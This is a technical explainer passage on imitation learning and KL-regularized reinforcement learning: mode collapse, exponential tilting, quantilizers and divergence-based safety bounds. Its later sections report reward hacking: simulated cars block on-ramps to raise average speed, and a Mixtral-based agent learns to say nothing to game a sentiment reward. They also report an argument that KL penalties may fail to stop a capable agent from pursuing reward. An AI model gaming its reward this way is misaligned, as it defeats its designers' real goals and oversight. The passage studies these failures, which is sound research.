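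The first term is the cloning loss over whole paths. The second penalizes sampled paths that are improbable under $\tilde P$, a rough model of the demonstrators. R2P2 needs this model because recordings do not reveal $P$ itself. It first trains $\tilde P$ to predict from an overhead map which places cars occupy, treating each moment separately, and then freezes it. Rhinehart and colleagues keep $\tilde P$ simple because a model that wrongly gave an ordinary path a tiny probability would impose an enormous penalty on it.

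R2P2 computes each position in a path as a mean plus scaled random noise. The noise can be recovered from any path, which gives $Q(x)$ exactly, and the sampled paths are differentiable, so training doesn't need policy gradients.

The table gives average log densities, which can be positive, for R2P2's strongest network and two alternatives. Higher is better in both columns.

| Dataset | Method | Real paths under the learner | Learner's paths under $\tilde P$ |
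|---|---|---|---|
| CaliForecasting | R2P2, first term only | 70.2 | −125.0 |
| CaliForecasting | R2P2, $\beta=0.1$ | 66.9 | −119.0 |
| CaliForecasting | CVAE | about 10.1 | −122.2 |
| CaliForecasting | GAIL | 27.4 | −221.5 |
| KITTI | R2P2, first term only | 67.7 | −131.6 |
| KITTI | R2P2, $\beta=0.3$ | 65.8 | −130.8 |

Across three network designs and two datasets, the second term improved the sampled paths in all six comparisons and reduced coverage in five. Some of the improvement comes from testing with the same $\tilde P$ used in training. But for the network in the table, the samples were also slightly closer to the real path on average.

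Since $H(Q,\tilde P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\tilde P)+H(Q)$, the second term makes this objective a blend of forward and reverse KL plus a penalty on the learner's entropy. Even a learner that could copy its demonstrators exactly would therefore favor the common modes. In the obstacle example, where 60% go left, 39% go right and 1% crash, suppose $\tilde P$ equals $P$. With $\beta=0.1$, the best unrestricted policy crashes in 0.7% of passes and otherwise stays close to the demonstrators. With $\beta=1$, it crashes in 0.2% of passes but goes left in 70%.

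R2P2 only forecasts, so a predicted path that runs into an obstacle does not cause a collision. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) later used R2P2's model to plan a car's route. One version could not react to traffic lights because its input did not include them, and neither term of the objective can make up for missing input.

Other objectives do interpolate between the two KLs. Minka's report describes a family with a parameter $\alpha$:

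$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1-\sum_xP(x)^\alpha Q(x)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

The divergence approaches forward KL as $\alpha$ goes to one and reverse KL as $\alpha$ goes to zero. In the obstacle example, the preferred policy switches between the spread policy and commit left at about $\alpha=0.32$. A learner that can represent the whole mixture will copy the crashes for any $\alpha$, as it would under either KL. Adjusting $\alpha$ changes which errors a limited learner makes but gives it no information about which demonstrators were good.

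### Sharpening a clone with temperature

The easiest way to narrow a cloned policy's action distribution is to lower its sampling temperature $T$, which replaces each probability $P(a)$ with one proportional to $P(a)^{1/T}$. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 split becomes about 84/16, and at 0.25 it becomes 97/3. Like mode-seeking objectives, this makes frequent behavior more likely whether or not it is good.

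Engineers usually apply the temperature at each step, which can favor different behavior than sharpening whole trajectories would. Suppose 40% of drivers take the motorway and 60% go through town, where they split evenly among ten routes. The motorway is the most common single route, so sharpening whole trips at $T=0.5$ would raise its share to 82%. Sharpening each decision at the same temperature would lower it to 31%, because most drivers turn toward town at the first junction.

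### A reward can overturn the majority

To select by quality, an engineer can give each behavior $x$ a reward $R(x)$ and train the clone to raise its average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original clone:

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

Here $P$ stands for the frozen clone, which the literature calls the reference policy. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

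$$P^*(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_xP(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Then $R(x)=\beta\log\big(P^*(x)/P(x)\big)+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into $J$ gives

$$J(Q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the learner, and the second is largest when $Q$ equals $P^*$. The best policy is therefore $P^*$, which is the clone with its probabilities multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled so that they sum to one. This operation is called exponential tilting.

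Suppose 70% of drivers are careless and earn a reward of 0, while 30% are careful and earn 1. Careful driving becomes the majority once $1/\beta$ exceeds $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. Its share is 54% with $\beta=1$, 76% with $\beta=0.5$, and 98% with $\beta=0.2$. The reward can therefore make careful driving the majority, whereas lowering the temperature would only make careless driving more common.

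GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues tested this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), using a toy problem with two good modes that had rewards of 1 and 0.75. The higher-reward mode was about seven times rarer in the reference policy. The formula predicts that this mode becomes more probable than the other when $\beta$ falls below 0.132. In training, the change happened between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

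The first stage needs broad coverage because tilting multiplies the clone's probabilities. If 2% of drivers know how to steer out of a skid, a reward of 1 with $\beta=0.2$ raises their share to 75%. But if the clone gives their technique zero probability, no reward under this objective can restore it.

The same target can also be fitted by forward KL, which turns the second stage into weighted cloning:

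$$\max_Q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[e^{R(x)/\beta}\log Q(x)\big].$$

With $\beta=0.2$, each careful recording counts 148 times as much as a careless one. This weighting requires a reward for the recorded behavior but no practice in the environment. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) describes both ways of fitting a tilted target with diffusion and flow policies. It notes that such flexible policies may reduce, but not remove, the usual difference between the two KLs.

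### Agents trained on human play

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya et al., 2022) applied the two-stage method to Minecraft. A model learned to imitate players from about 70,000 hours of online video, using key presses and mouse movements inferred by a separate network. The model had a wide range of skills but used them rarely. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for paid players.

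In the second stage, the agent earned rewards for the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe, with a KL penalty toward the clone. An agent that started from random behavior earned almost no reward. One that started from the broad clone reached a reward of about 13 but never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues say this was probably because the clone was so unlikely to smelt it. An agent that started from a clone given extra training on videos of the early game reached 25 and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

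Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agent forgot skills it would need later while it was still learning to collect wood. The run without the penalty also had a lower learning rate, and each result came from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The penalty's weight halved about every 1,400 training iterations, so it protected unused skills early on but let the final agent pursue the reward even if that took it far from human play.

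This later narrowing may have made the agent worse at exploration. *GROOT* (2023) compared the VPT agent before and after reinforcement learning and found that the earlier version did better on exploration tasks. The paper attributes this to the exploratory videos in that version's training data. But the later agent began as a copy of the earlier one, so reinforcement learning probably weakened some of what the agent had learned from those videos.

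Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, chose a task with clearly separate modes. In the game Bleeding Edge, players start on a small island and run to one of three jump pads, which takes about ten seconds. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad. They trained it in four steps:

1. They cloned 9,875 hours of human play. The clone reached a pad in 56% of attempts and used all three, with a bias toward the middle one.
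2. They continued cloning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad. Success rose to 89%, and the agent used the pads more evenly.
3. They trained a reward model on pairs of the agent's own runs. A fixed rule stood in for human judges, ranking the desired pad above the others and any pad above failure, with faster runs preferred.
4. They used reinforcement learning to increase the reward over 9,600 attempts.

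The final agent consistently reached the chosen pad. The reward model in step 3 learns a score $r(\tau)$ for each run by assuming that a judge prefers run A to run B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} .$$

About 100 comparisons were enough for it to agree with the rule on over 90% of new pairs. Part of the selection also came from the balanced recordings in step 2, which changed the mixture so that every pad was common before the reward favored one.

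Pretraining made the agent more robust. When Jelley and colleagues trained on the 300 runs alone, about 20% of attempts failed, twice as many as with pretraining, and the agent used the pads less evenly. The pretrained agent could often correct itself after drifting off the demonstrated paths.

A policy cloned from varied players may still lack their variety. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024) found that human players of Bleeding Edge differed widely along three behavioral dimensions, but an agent trained to play the game did not show the same variation. Engineers therefore need to check a clone's coverage before relying on a reward to select among its behaviors.

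An overconfident clone can also disrupt the second stage. For two Gaussian policies, the KL penalty includes the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the clone's standard deviation. A difference of 0.1 between the means adds 0.5 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but 50 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.01. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reduced a clone's variance without changing its average actions. The penalty and its gradients exploded, and training became unstable.

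### When the best policy has only one mode

The exponential in the tilting formula makes small reward differences decisive. GX-Chen and colleagues give the ratio between any two behaviors in the best policy:

$$\log\frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(y)}=\log\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}+\frac{R(x)-R(y)}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.001$, a value they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one behavior about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before optimization. A driving style that is slightly worse, or that a reward model mistakenly scores slightly lower, effectively disappears. Perfect optimization would not prevent this, because the optimal policy has only one mode.

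*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but reaches the opposite conclusion, that collapse cannot happen, because the best policy gives every action some probability if the reference policy does. However, that probability can be $10^{-43}$, which is too small for the action ever to be sampled in practice.

Reversing the KL penalty seems a natural fix, since forward KL severely punishes omission. The objective is then $\mathbb{E}_Q[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. Setting its derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\Lambda$ that makes the probabilities add to one, gives

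$$R(x)+\beta\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}-\Lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(x)=\frac{\beta P(x)}{\Lambda-R(x)} .$$

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the optimum for this penalty. $\Lambda$ must exceed the highest reward, so a behavior whose reward is $\Delta$ below the highest keeps less than $\beta/\Delta$ of its original probability. This bound goes to zero as $\beta$ does. The table shows how much careless driving remains in the 70/30 example.

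| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 5 in a billion | 3.4% |
| 0.01 | about $10^{-43}$ | 0.7% |

A forward-KL penalty therefore does not prevent collapse, but it makes the decline far slower than a reverse-KL penalty does. Careful driving reaches 99% when the reward gap is about 5.4 times $\beta$ under reverse KL and about 70 times $\beta$ under forward KL. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that a finite threshold of this kind exists for any fixed KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty.

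GX-Chen and colleagues originally concluded that coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength, the rewards and the reference policy, and less on the type of KL. The revised abstract on their project page, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), gives the regularizer a larger role because it helps determine the target's shape. The table supports this revision, since at $\beta=0.05$ one penalty leaves a visible minority and the other leaves almost none.

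When two behaviors earn the same reward, both penalties preserve the ratio of their probabilities in the reference policy, for any $\beta$. This is usual in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse if the reference policy strongly favors one answer, because the rare answer stays rare. But if a cloned policy passes an obstacle on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%, and both routes earn the same reward, the optimal policy under either penalty keeps that split. The claim that the objective is built to collapse is therefore too broad, since it doesn't always hold when rewards are equal.

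### Collapse on the way to the best policy

Training can lose modes that the optimal policy would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a language model equally for writing "1" or "2" in the correct format. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model preferred. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimal policy, which would have kept the preference for 1.

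Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the policy gradient, which pushes each outcome in proportion to its current probability. For a softmax policy with no penalty, the ratio between two outcomes therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i(r_i-\bar r)-p_j(r_j-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one gains faster.

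Suppose a learner passes on the left 42% of the time, passes on the right 28% and crashes 30%. Passing on either side earns the same reward, and crashing earns none. Safe passes are initially split 60/40 between left and right. When training has cut crashes to 1%, the split is 78/22, and at 0.1% it is about 90/10. The shift toward the left does not itself raise average reward, which is the same for every split at a given crash rate.

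Sinha and colleagues describe the imbalance as growing exponentially, but it grows more slowly when the outcomes are equally good, because the outcomes' advantage over the average shrinks as failures disappear. Sinha and colleagues also say the equation holds despite KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty adds its own term to the gradient, and the tilted policy is the unique optimum of the combined objective. Their result best describes training with no KL penalty or one too weak to matter.

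Losing variety can eventually damage the skill that the reward was meant to improve. Huang and colleagues trained language models from two families with five reinforcement-learning recipes, including one with a KL penalty and one with a Jensen-Shannon penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then dropped abruptly. The models also became increasingly unable to use distinct solution methods when prompted to, which suggests that they had lost more than a few redundant styles.

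### Whether narrowing is a problem

Some researchers prefer the narrower policy. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a reverse-KL penalty worked better than forward KL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) compared using each direction to limit how far an update moves from the policy that generated its data. Forward KL gave steadier training but lower final performance.

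The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that mode-seeking can protect old knowledge. Fine-tuning by forward KL has to cover the new examples, which may draw probability away from earlier skills. Reinforcement learning can improve the behavior it samples for the new task and leave the rest alone. But this argument concerns skills used on different tasks. It is less reassuring about several ways of doing the same task, because they compete for probability in the same state.

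The direction of KL may also matter more during training than at the end. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) analyzes a simple policy with a separate score for each option. Both directions should eventually reach the same target, but reverse KL moves probability more aggressively and may at first raise only some of several equally good options. Stopping training early could therefore produce a narrower policy than the target.

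### Proposed repairs

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the best policy covers every good behavior. Their method, MARA, chooses a threshold for good behavior and takes the good sample $z$ that the reference policy considers most likely. Every good sample $y$ then receives the reward

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\log\frac{P(z)}{P(y)} .$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference policy's preference. If passing on the left and on the right are both good, a cloned policy that splits 70/30 between them leads to a policy that splits 50/50.

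In the "1 or 2" test, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. On creative questions for a chat model, MARA with a forward-KL penalty produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for the standard method GRPO and 4.01 for the original model. It did not improve on GRPO in a measure of variety in meaning. MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual samples rather than modes, so a mode with many possible wordings still gets more probability than a mode with few.

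Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the current frequency of its outcome. This stops training from favoring outcomes because they are common, so each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward. In a grid world with several equally good goals, GRPO settled on one goal, while their version reached all of them. But proportional sampling keeps mediocre behavior. If careless driving earned 0.5 and careful driving earned 1, the agent would still drive carelessly a third of the time.

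*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes mode collapse to reverse KL and proposes DMPO, which approximates forward KL. For each problem, DMPO samples a group of answers, sets target probabilities proportional to $e^{R/\alpha}$ within the group, and penalizes the squared difference between those targets and the learner's relative probabilities. On optimization problems such as route planning, DMPO's solution quality reached 43.9% of a strong reference score, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

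This result does not show that the direction of KL was responsible. DMPO changes the target as well as the measure of mismatch, and it uses squared error rather than forward KL. If $\alpha$ were close to zero and one answer had the highest reward, even minimizing exact forward KL would put nearly all the probability on that answer. The group also comes from the current policy, so a mode the policy no longer samples gets no direct correction.

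*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected f-divergences other than reverse KL as a remedy for lost diversity. *SAGE* (2026) keeps reverse KL but shifts the reference policy toward underused continuations where the model is uncertain and several continuations look plausible. It keeps a reference policy because removing it can let the model exploit flaws in the reward.

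Huang and colleagues' fix, Mesh Learning, comes closest to preserving separate demonstrators. Another language model lists several solution methods for each training problem, and the learner trains on each method in a separate group of attempts. A penalty keeps any method from improving much faster than the others. Accuracy rose by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines. A person or another model must name the methods in advance, so a method missing from the list does not get this protection.

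## What each divergence guarantees about the agent's behavior

A reward can improve a cloned agent's behavior, but anyone who deploys the agent also needs to know what it won't do. When researchers call one imitation objective safer than another, they usually mean that it produces a more bounded or more predictable agent, but "predictable" has several meanings.

### Bounded and predictable agents

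An agent is bounded if there is a known limit on how often it does things its demonstrators rarely or never do. The limit only covers departures from the demonstrators, so an agent that copies reckless drivers exactly still counts as bounded.

"Predictable" can mean that a trained agent does much the same thing each time it faces the same situation. It can also mean that the agent takes each action as often as a known population does, so that an insurer with records of the demonstrators could forecast the agent's accidents. Or it can mean that a second training run on the same data would produce an agent that behaves the same way.

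An agent can have one of these properties without the others. An exact clone of the drivers in the obstacle example goes left 60% of the time, whichever training run produced it, but no one can predict which way it will go next. By contrast, each collapsed diffusion policy on Push-T nearly always turned the block in one direction, but that direction depended on the random seed.

The difference matters most when many machines run the same policy. Suppose 1% of drivers always crash at a certain junction, and a company installs one trained agent in 1,000 cars. If the agent clones the pooled drivers, about 10 cars crash on their first pass. If training instead picks one driver at random to clone, there is a 99% chance that no car crashes and a 1% chance that all of them do. The expected number of crashes is 10 in both cases.

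### From a divergence to a limit on one act

Let $E$ be an event, such as a trip that includes a crash. Write $a$ for its probability under the demonstrators and $b$ for its probability under the learner. The data-processing inequality states that a divergence can't increase when we lump outcomes together. If we lump all trips into those with $E$ and those without it, we get

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\;\ge\;a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

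and the same formula with $a$ and $b$ exchanged for reverse KL. Ke and colleagues prove this inequality for all f-divergences from convexity, and use it to compare trajectories with state-action pairs. Applied to an event, it turns one number for the whole policy into a limit on any act we care to name.

If no demonstrator ever does $E$, then $a=0$ and the forward-KL inequality becomes

$$b\;\le\;1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)} .$$

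With a forward KL of at most 0.1 nats, the learner can do $E$ in up to 9.5% of trips. This limit can't be lowered, because a learner that copies its demonstrators in 90.5% of trips and does $E$ in the rest has a forward KL of 0.1 nats. A Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.1 nats allows $E$ in up to 26% of trips. Under any finite limit on reverse KL, the learner can never do $E$, because doing it with any positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

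The gap between 9.5% and zero makes reverse KL look better than it is, because few acts have a probability of exactly zero among real people. If demonstrators do $E$ once in a million trips, a learner with a reverse KL of 0.1 can do it in up to about 1.2% of trips, or 12,000 times as often. If they do it once in a billion trips, the limit is still 0.7%. Reverse KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's probability and the demonstrators', so making an act a thousand times rarer among demonstrators adds only 6.9 nats to the penalty for each occurrence.

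Forward KL gives a stronger guarantee against omissions than reverse KL. With a reverse KL of 0.1, a learner can drop any behavior that appears in up to 9.5% of the expert's trips, which could include a safety habit such as stopping to rest on a long drive.

### How the limits weaken over a long task

The KL divergence of a trajectory is a sum over its steps. A forward KL of 0.001 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 steps, which raises the upper limit on the probability that the agent takes an action no demonstrator would take at some point in the trajectory to 63%.

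A simple clone can reach that limit. For small problems, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes a cloning rule that adds one to every action's count, so no action gets zero probability. Suppose each state has three actions, one of which no demonstrator took, and the recordings include 1,000 visits to each state. The clone then has a 1/1,003 chance of taking an unused action at each step, and 63% of its 1,000-step runs include at least one.

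The paper also proves how small the forward KL over whole trajectories must be. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $N$ recorded runs, it is with probability at least $1-\delta$ no larger than

$$\frac{6SAH\,\log(2e^4N)\,\log(12HN^2/\delta)}{N}+\frac{18AH}{N} .$$

For 10 states, 3 actions, 20 steps and $\delta=0.05$, a million recordings guarantee only that the divergence is at most 2.4 nats, so the agent could still take an undemonstrated action in up to 91% of runs. A hundred million recordings lower that limit to about 4%. These are worst-case bounds, and most cloned agents would do better.

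The bound that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning with the log loss is much more useful when its conditions hold, but they are unlikely to hold for recordings of a varied group of people. In the earlier example with a million policies and 10,000 recordings, the bound limits the squared Hellinger distance to 0.0034, so an undemonstrated act can occur in at most 0.34% of runs, regardless of their length.

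Reverse KL also adds up over steps. If the total over a trip is 1 nat, an act that the expert takes in one trip in a million can occur in up to 9.5% of the learner's trips. Most of this divergence can come from a single decision that changes the rest of the trip.

### Capping the ratio

A KL divergence is an average, so a behavior that the learner produces far more often than the demonstrators do adds little to it if the learner still produces that behavior rarely. A stricter condition is that $Q(x)\le cP(x)$ for every behavior $x$, which guarantees that the learner produces each behavior at most $c$ times as often as the demonstrators do.

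Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a decision rule with such a cap. It ranks the demonstrators' possible behaviors by a utility function, keeps the top fraction $q$ of their probability, and picks at random from what remains. Within that top fraction $Q(x)=P(x)/q$, and elsewhere $Q(x)=0$. For any cost $C(x)\ge0$ that the utility function ignores, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_P[C].$$

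With $q=0.1$, the quantilizer performs an act at most once in 100,000 trips if demonstrators do it once in a million. Its reverse KL is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, but a reverse KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would allow the same act in 20% of trips.

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this cost limit. A limit that holds for every possible cost function requires $Q\le P/q$ everywhere, and expected utility is highest under that cap when $Q$ gives the highest-utility behaviors as much probability as allowed, starting with the best. Sampling ten behaviors from the demonstrators and choosing the best also obeys the cap for $q=0.1$, since a rare act can be chosen only if it appears among the ten samples.

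The cap applies to good behavior too. If 2% of drivers know how to steer out of a skid, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ can use their technique at most 20% of the time, whereas exponential tilting raised that frequency to 75%.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of six decisions, the ratio for the whole sequence can reach $10^6$, so the upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-million sequence is 100%. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when typical actions tend to have very high or very low utility. The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrators' own actions have small hidden costs. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption by arguing that teachers may overlook some failures when they write a reward, but shouldn't overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

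### A chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty that falls between reverse KL and a hard cap. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\Big],\qquad b\;\le\;a+\sqrt{\chi^2\,a(1-a)} .$$

The second formula is the limit on an event. The table shows the highest rate that each rule allows the learner.

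| Demonstrators' rate | Forward KL ≤ 0.1 | Reverse KL ≤ 0.1 | Chi-squared ≤ 0.1 | $Q\le10P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 4.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 71% | 72% | 66% | 100% |

The columns differ in strictness. Chi-squared is never smaller than reverse KL, so keeping chi-squared below 0.1 is harder than keeping reverse KL below 0.1. The tenfold cap is by far the strictest rule for very rare acts and the loosest for common ones. For an act that half the demonstrators do, forward and reverse KL set nearly the same limit.

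Laidlaw and colleagues use the penalty against reward hacking, in which an agent scores higher on the reward function it was given but does worse by the designer's real standard. In a traffic simulation, for example, automated cars could raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which let cars on the highway move freely but left the rest waiting indefinitely.

Their theorem assumes that the given reward and the true one have a correlation of $r$ in the behavior of a trusted base policy, which plays the role of $P$. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

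$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{gain in given reward}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With $r=0.8$, a policy that gains 0.5 on the given reward at a chi-squared of 0.36 is certain to gain at least 0.175 on the true one. If the chi-squared is 1 instead, the lower bound is negative, and the policy could be worse than the base policy.

The penalties were tested in five environments, comparing either only the action probabilities in each state or the full state-action distribution. The table shows the median true reward over five seeds, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. For a chatbot, a whole response counts as one action, so the two comparisons are the same.

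| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, state-action | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | |
| Chi-squared, state-action | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | |

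In glucose control, what the penalty compared mattered far more than which divergence it used. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. Chi-squared had a clear advantage over KL only in the gridworld. Each entry uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which an engineer normally couldn't measure. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

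### The safety case for reverse KL

Ke and colleagues argue that when the policy class can't match the demonstrators, the learner should fall back on one of the demonstrated modes. They call this failure "predictable and safe" for many tasks, because people have already seen the demonstrators behave that way. Arenz and Neumann similarly consider the mode averaging that forward KL can cause potentially dangerous.

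The event bounds support this argument, but they require the true reverse KL, which nobody can measure from recordings. Ke and colleagues concede that, without assumptions about the two distributions, a finite sample gives no finite upper bound on it. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound, which does not limit how likely any act is. Arenz and Neumann point out that density ratios are especially hard to estimate in regions that neither the learner nor the expert visits, and a new kind of failure is likely to begin there.

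Recording more trips helps only slowly. If 10,000 recorded trips contain no instance of a particular act, we can be 95% confident that demonstrators do it in fewer than 3 trips per 10,000. If they did it at that rate, a learner with a true reverse KL of 0.1 could still do it in up to 2.8% of trips.

Forward KL has a weaker guarantee but is easier to certify. The cloning loss equals forward KL plus the demonstrators' entropy, which can't be negative when actions are discrete. Forward KL is therefore never larger than the cloning loss, which an engineer can estimate on held-out recordings. This limit is useful only when demonstrators are nearly deterministic, because otherwise their entropy makes the loss much larger than forward KL. If an engineer can recognize an act, testing for it is often better than using either divergence. If the act never occurs in 3,000 test runs, it occurs in fewer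 than 0.1% of runs under the test conditions, with 95% confidence, regardless of the training objective.

Ke and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to add Gaussian noise to both the learner's and the expert's behavior, which keeps the divergence finite and makes training smoother. However, it also removes the strict ban on undemonstrated acts, because the noise gives every act some probability. The second is to add a direct penalty to the training loss for acts the engineer knows demonstrators avoid, such as driving through obstacles. This penalty doesn't depend on a density ratio, but it covers only the dangers the engineer anticipated.

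The ban also applies only to the kind of event that the objective compares. Methods such as AIRL compare state-action pairs, so a learner can combine steps that demonstrators took into a trajectory that none of them followed, as in the example of the road with two obstacles.

An agent that keeps only one mode acts less randomly, but its initialization can determine which mode it keeps. An engineer who wants the same behavior after retraining would have to reuse the initialization or check each new agent.

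The more serious objection is that all of these limits are relative to the demonstrators' own rate, so they offer little protection against a harmful habit that most drivers share, such as rolling through stop signs.

### When the demonstrators' distribution is itself a model

Developers often have no access to $P$, so the KL penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the agent near a trained imitator instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty may fail to restrain a capable agent.

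Cloning makes $\mathrm{KL}(P\|B)$ small, where $B$ is the imitator, and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|B)$ small, but neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. Suppose the trusted demonstrators never do a certain act, the imitator and the agent both do it 5% of the time, and all three otherwise behave alike. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|B)$ is about 0.05 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|B)$ is zero, but $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite.

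The divergence here is infinite even though it describes a probability of only 5%. The event bounds can still be applied in sequence. If the imitator's forward KL is 0.001, it takes an undemonstrated action at most 0.1% of the time, and an agent within 0.1 nats of the imitator does so at most 3.7% of the time. But the 0.1% limit holds only on average over situations that demonstrators faced. In a new kind of situation, nothing limits how much probability the imitator gives to an action the demonstrators would never take.

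Cohen and colleagues build their argument on such situations:

1. A careful imitator in a new situation doesn't know what the demonstrators would do, so it must give some probability to acts they would never choose.
2. A reinforcement learner can find those acts and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "search for whatever yields the most reward".
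4. An imitator that favors simple explanations should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

The theorem makes this precise for an idealized imitator that considers every computable policy and gives a program of $n$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-n}$. For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, there is another that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues reward. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the second program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so the data before then don't change their relative weight. An agent that starts to pursue reward after the event therefore incurs a total KL of at most $\Delta\log2$ nats (13.9 nats for 20 extra bits), however long it continues.

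More demonstrations help only by increasing the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's, and a separate model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent's architecture capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

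When allowed to diverge from Mixtral, the original model, by up to 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the switch to silence used nearly the whole limit, and the agent succeeded only part of the time. A language model acting as judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

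An allowance of 10 nats is generous under the event bounds, since it would let an agent do a one-in-a-million act 76% of the time. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat total, the divergence per token was lower, yet a larger share of the teacher's replies were empty.

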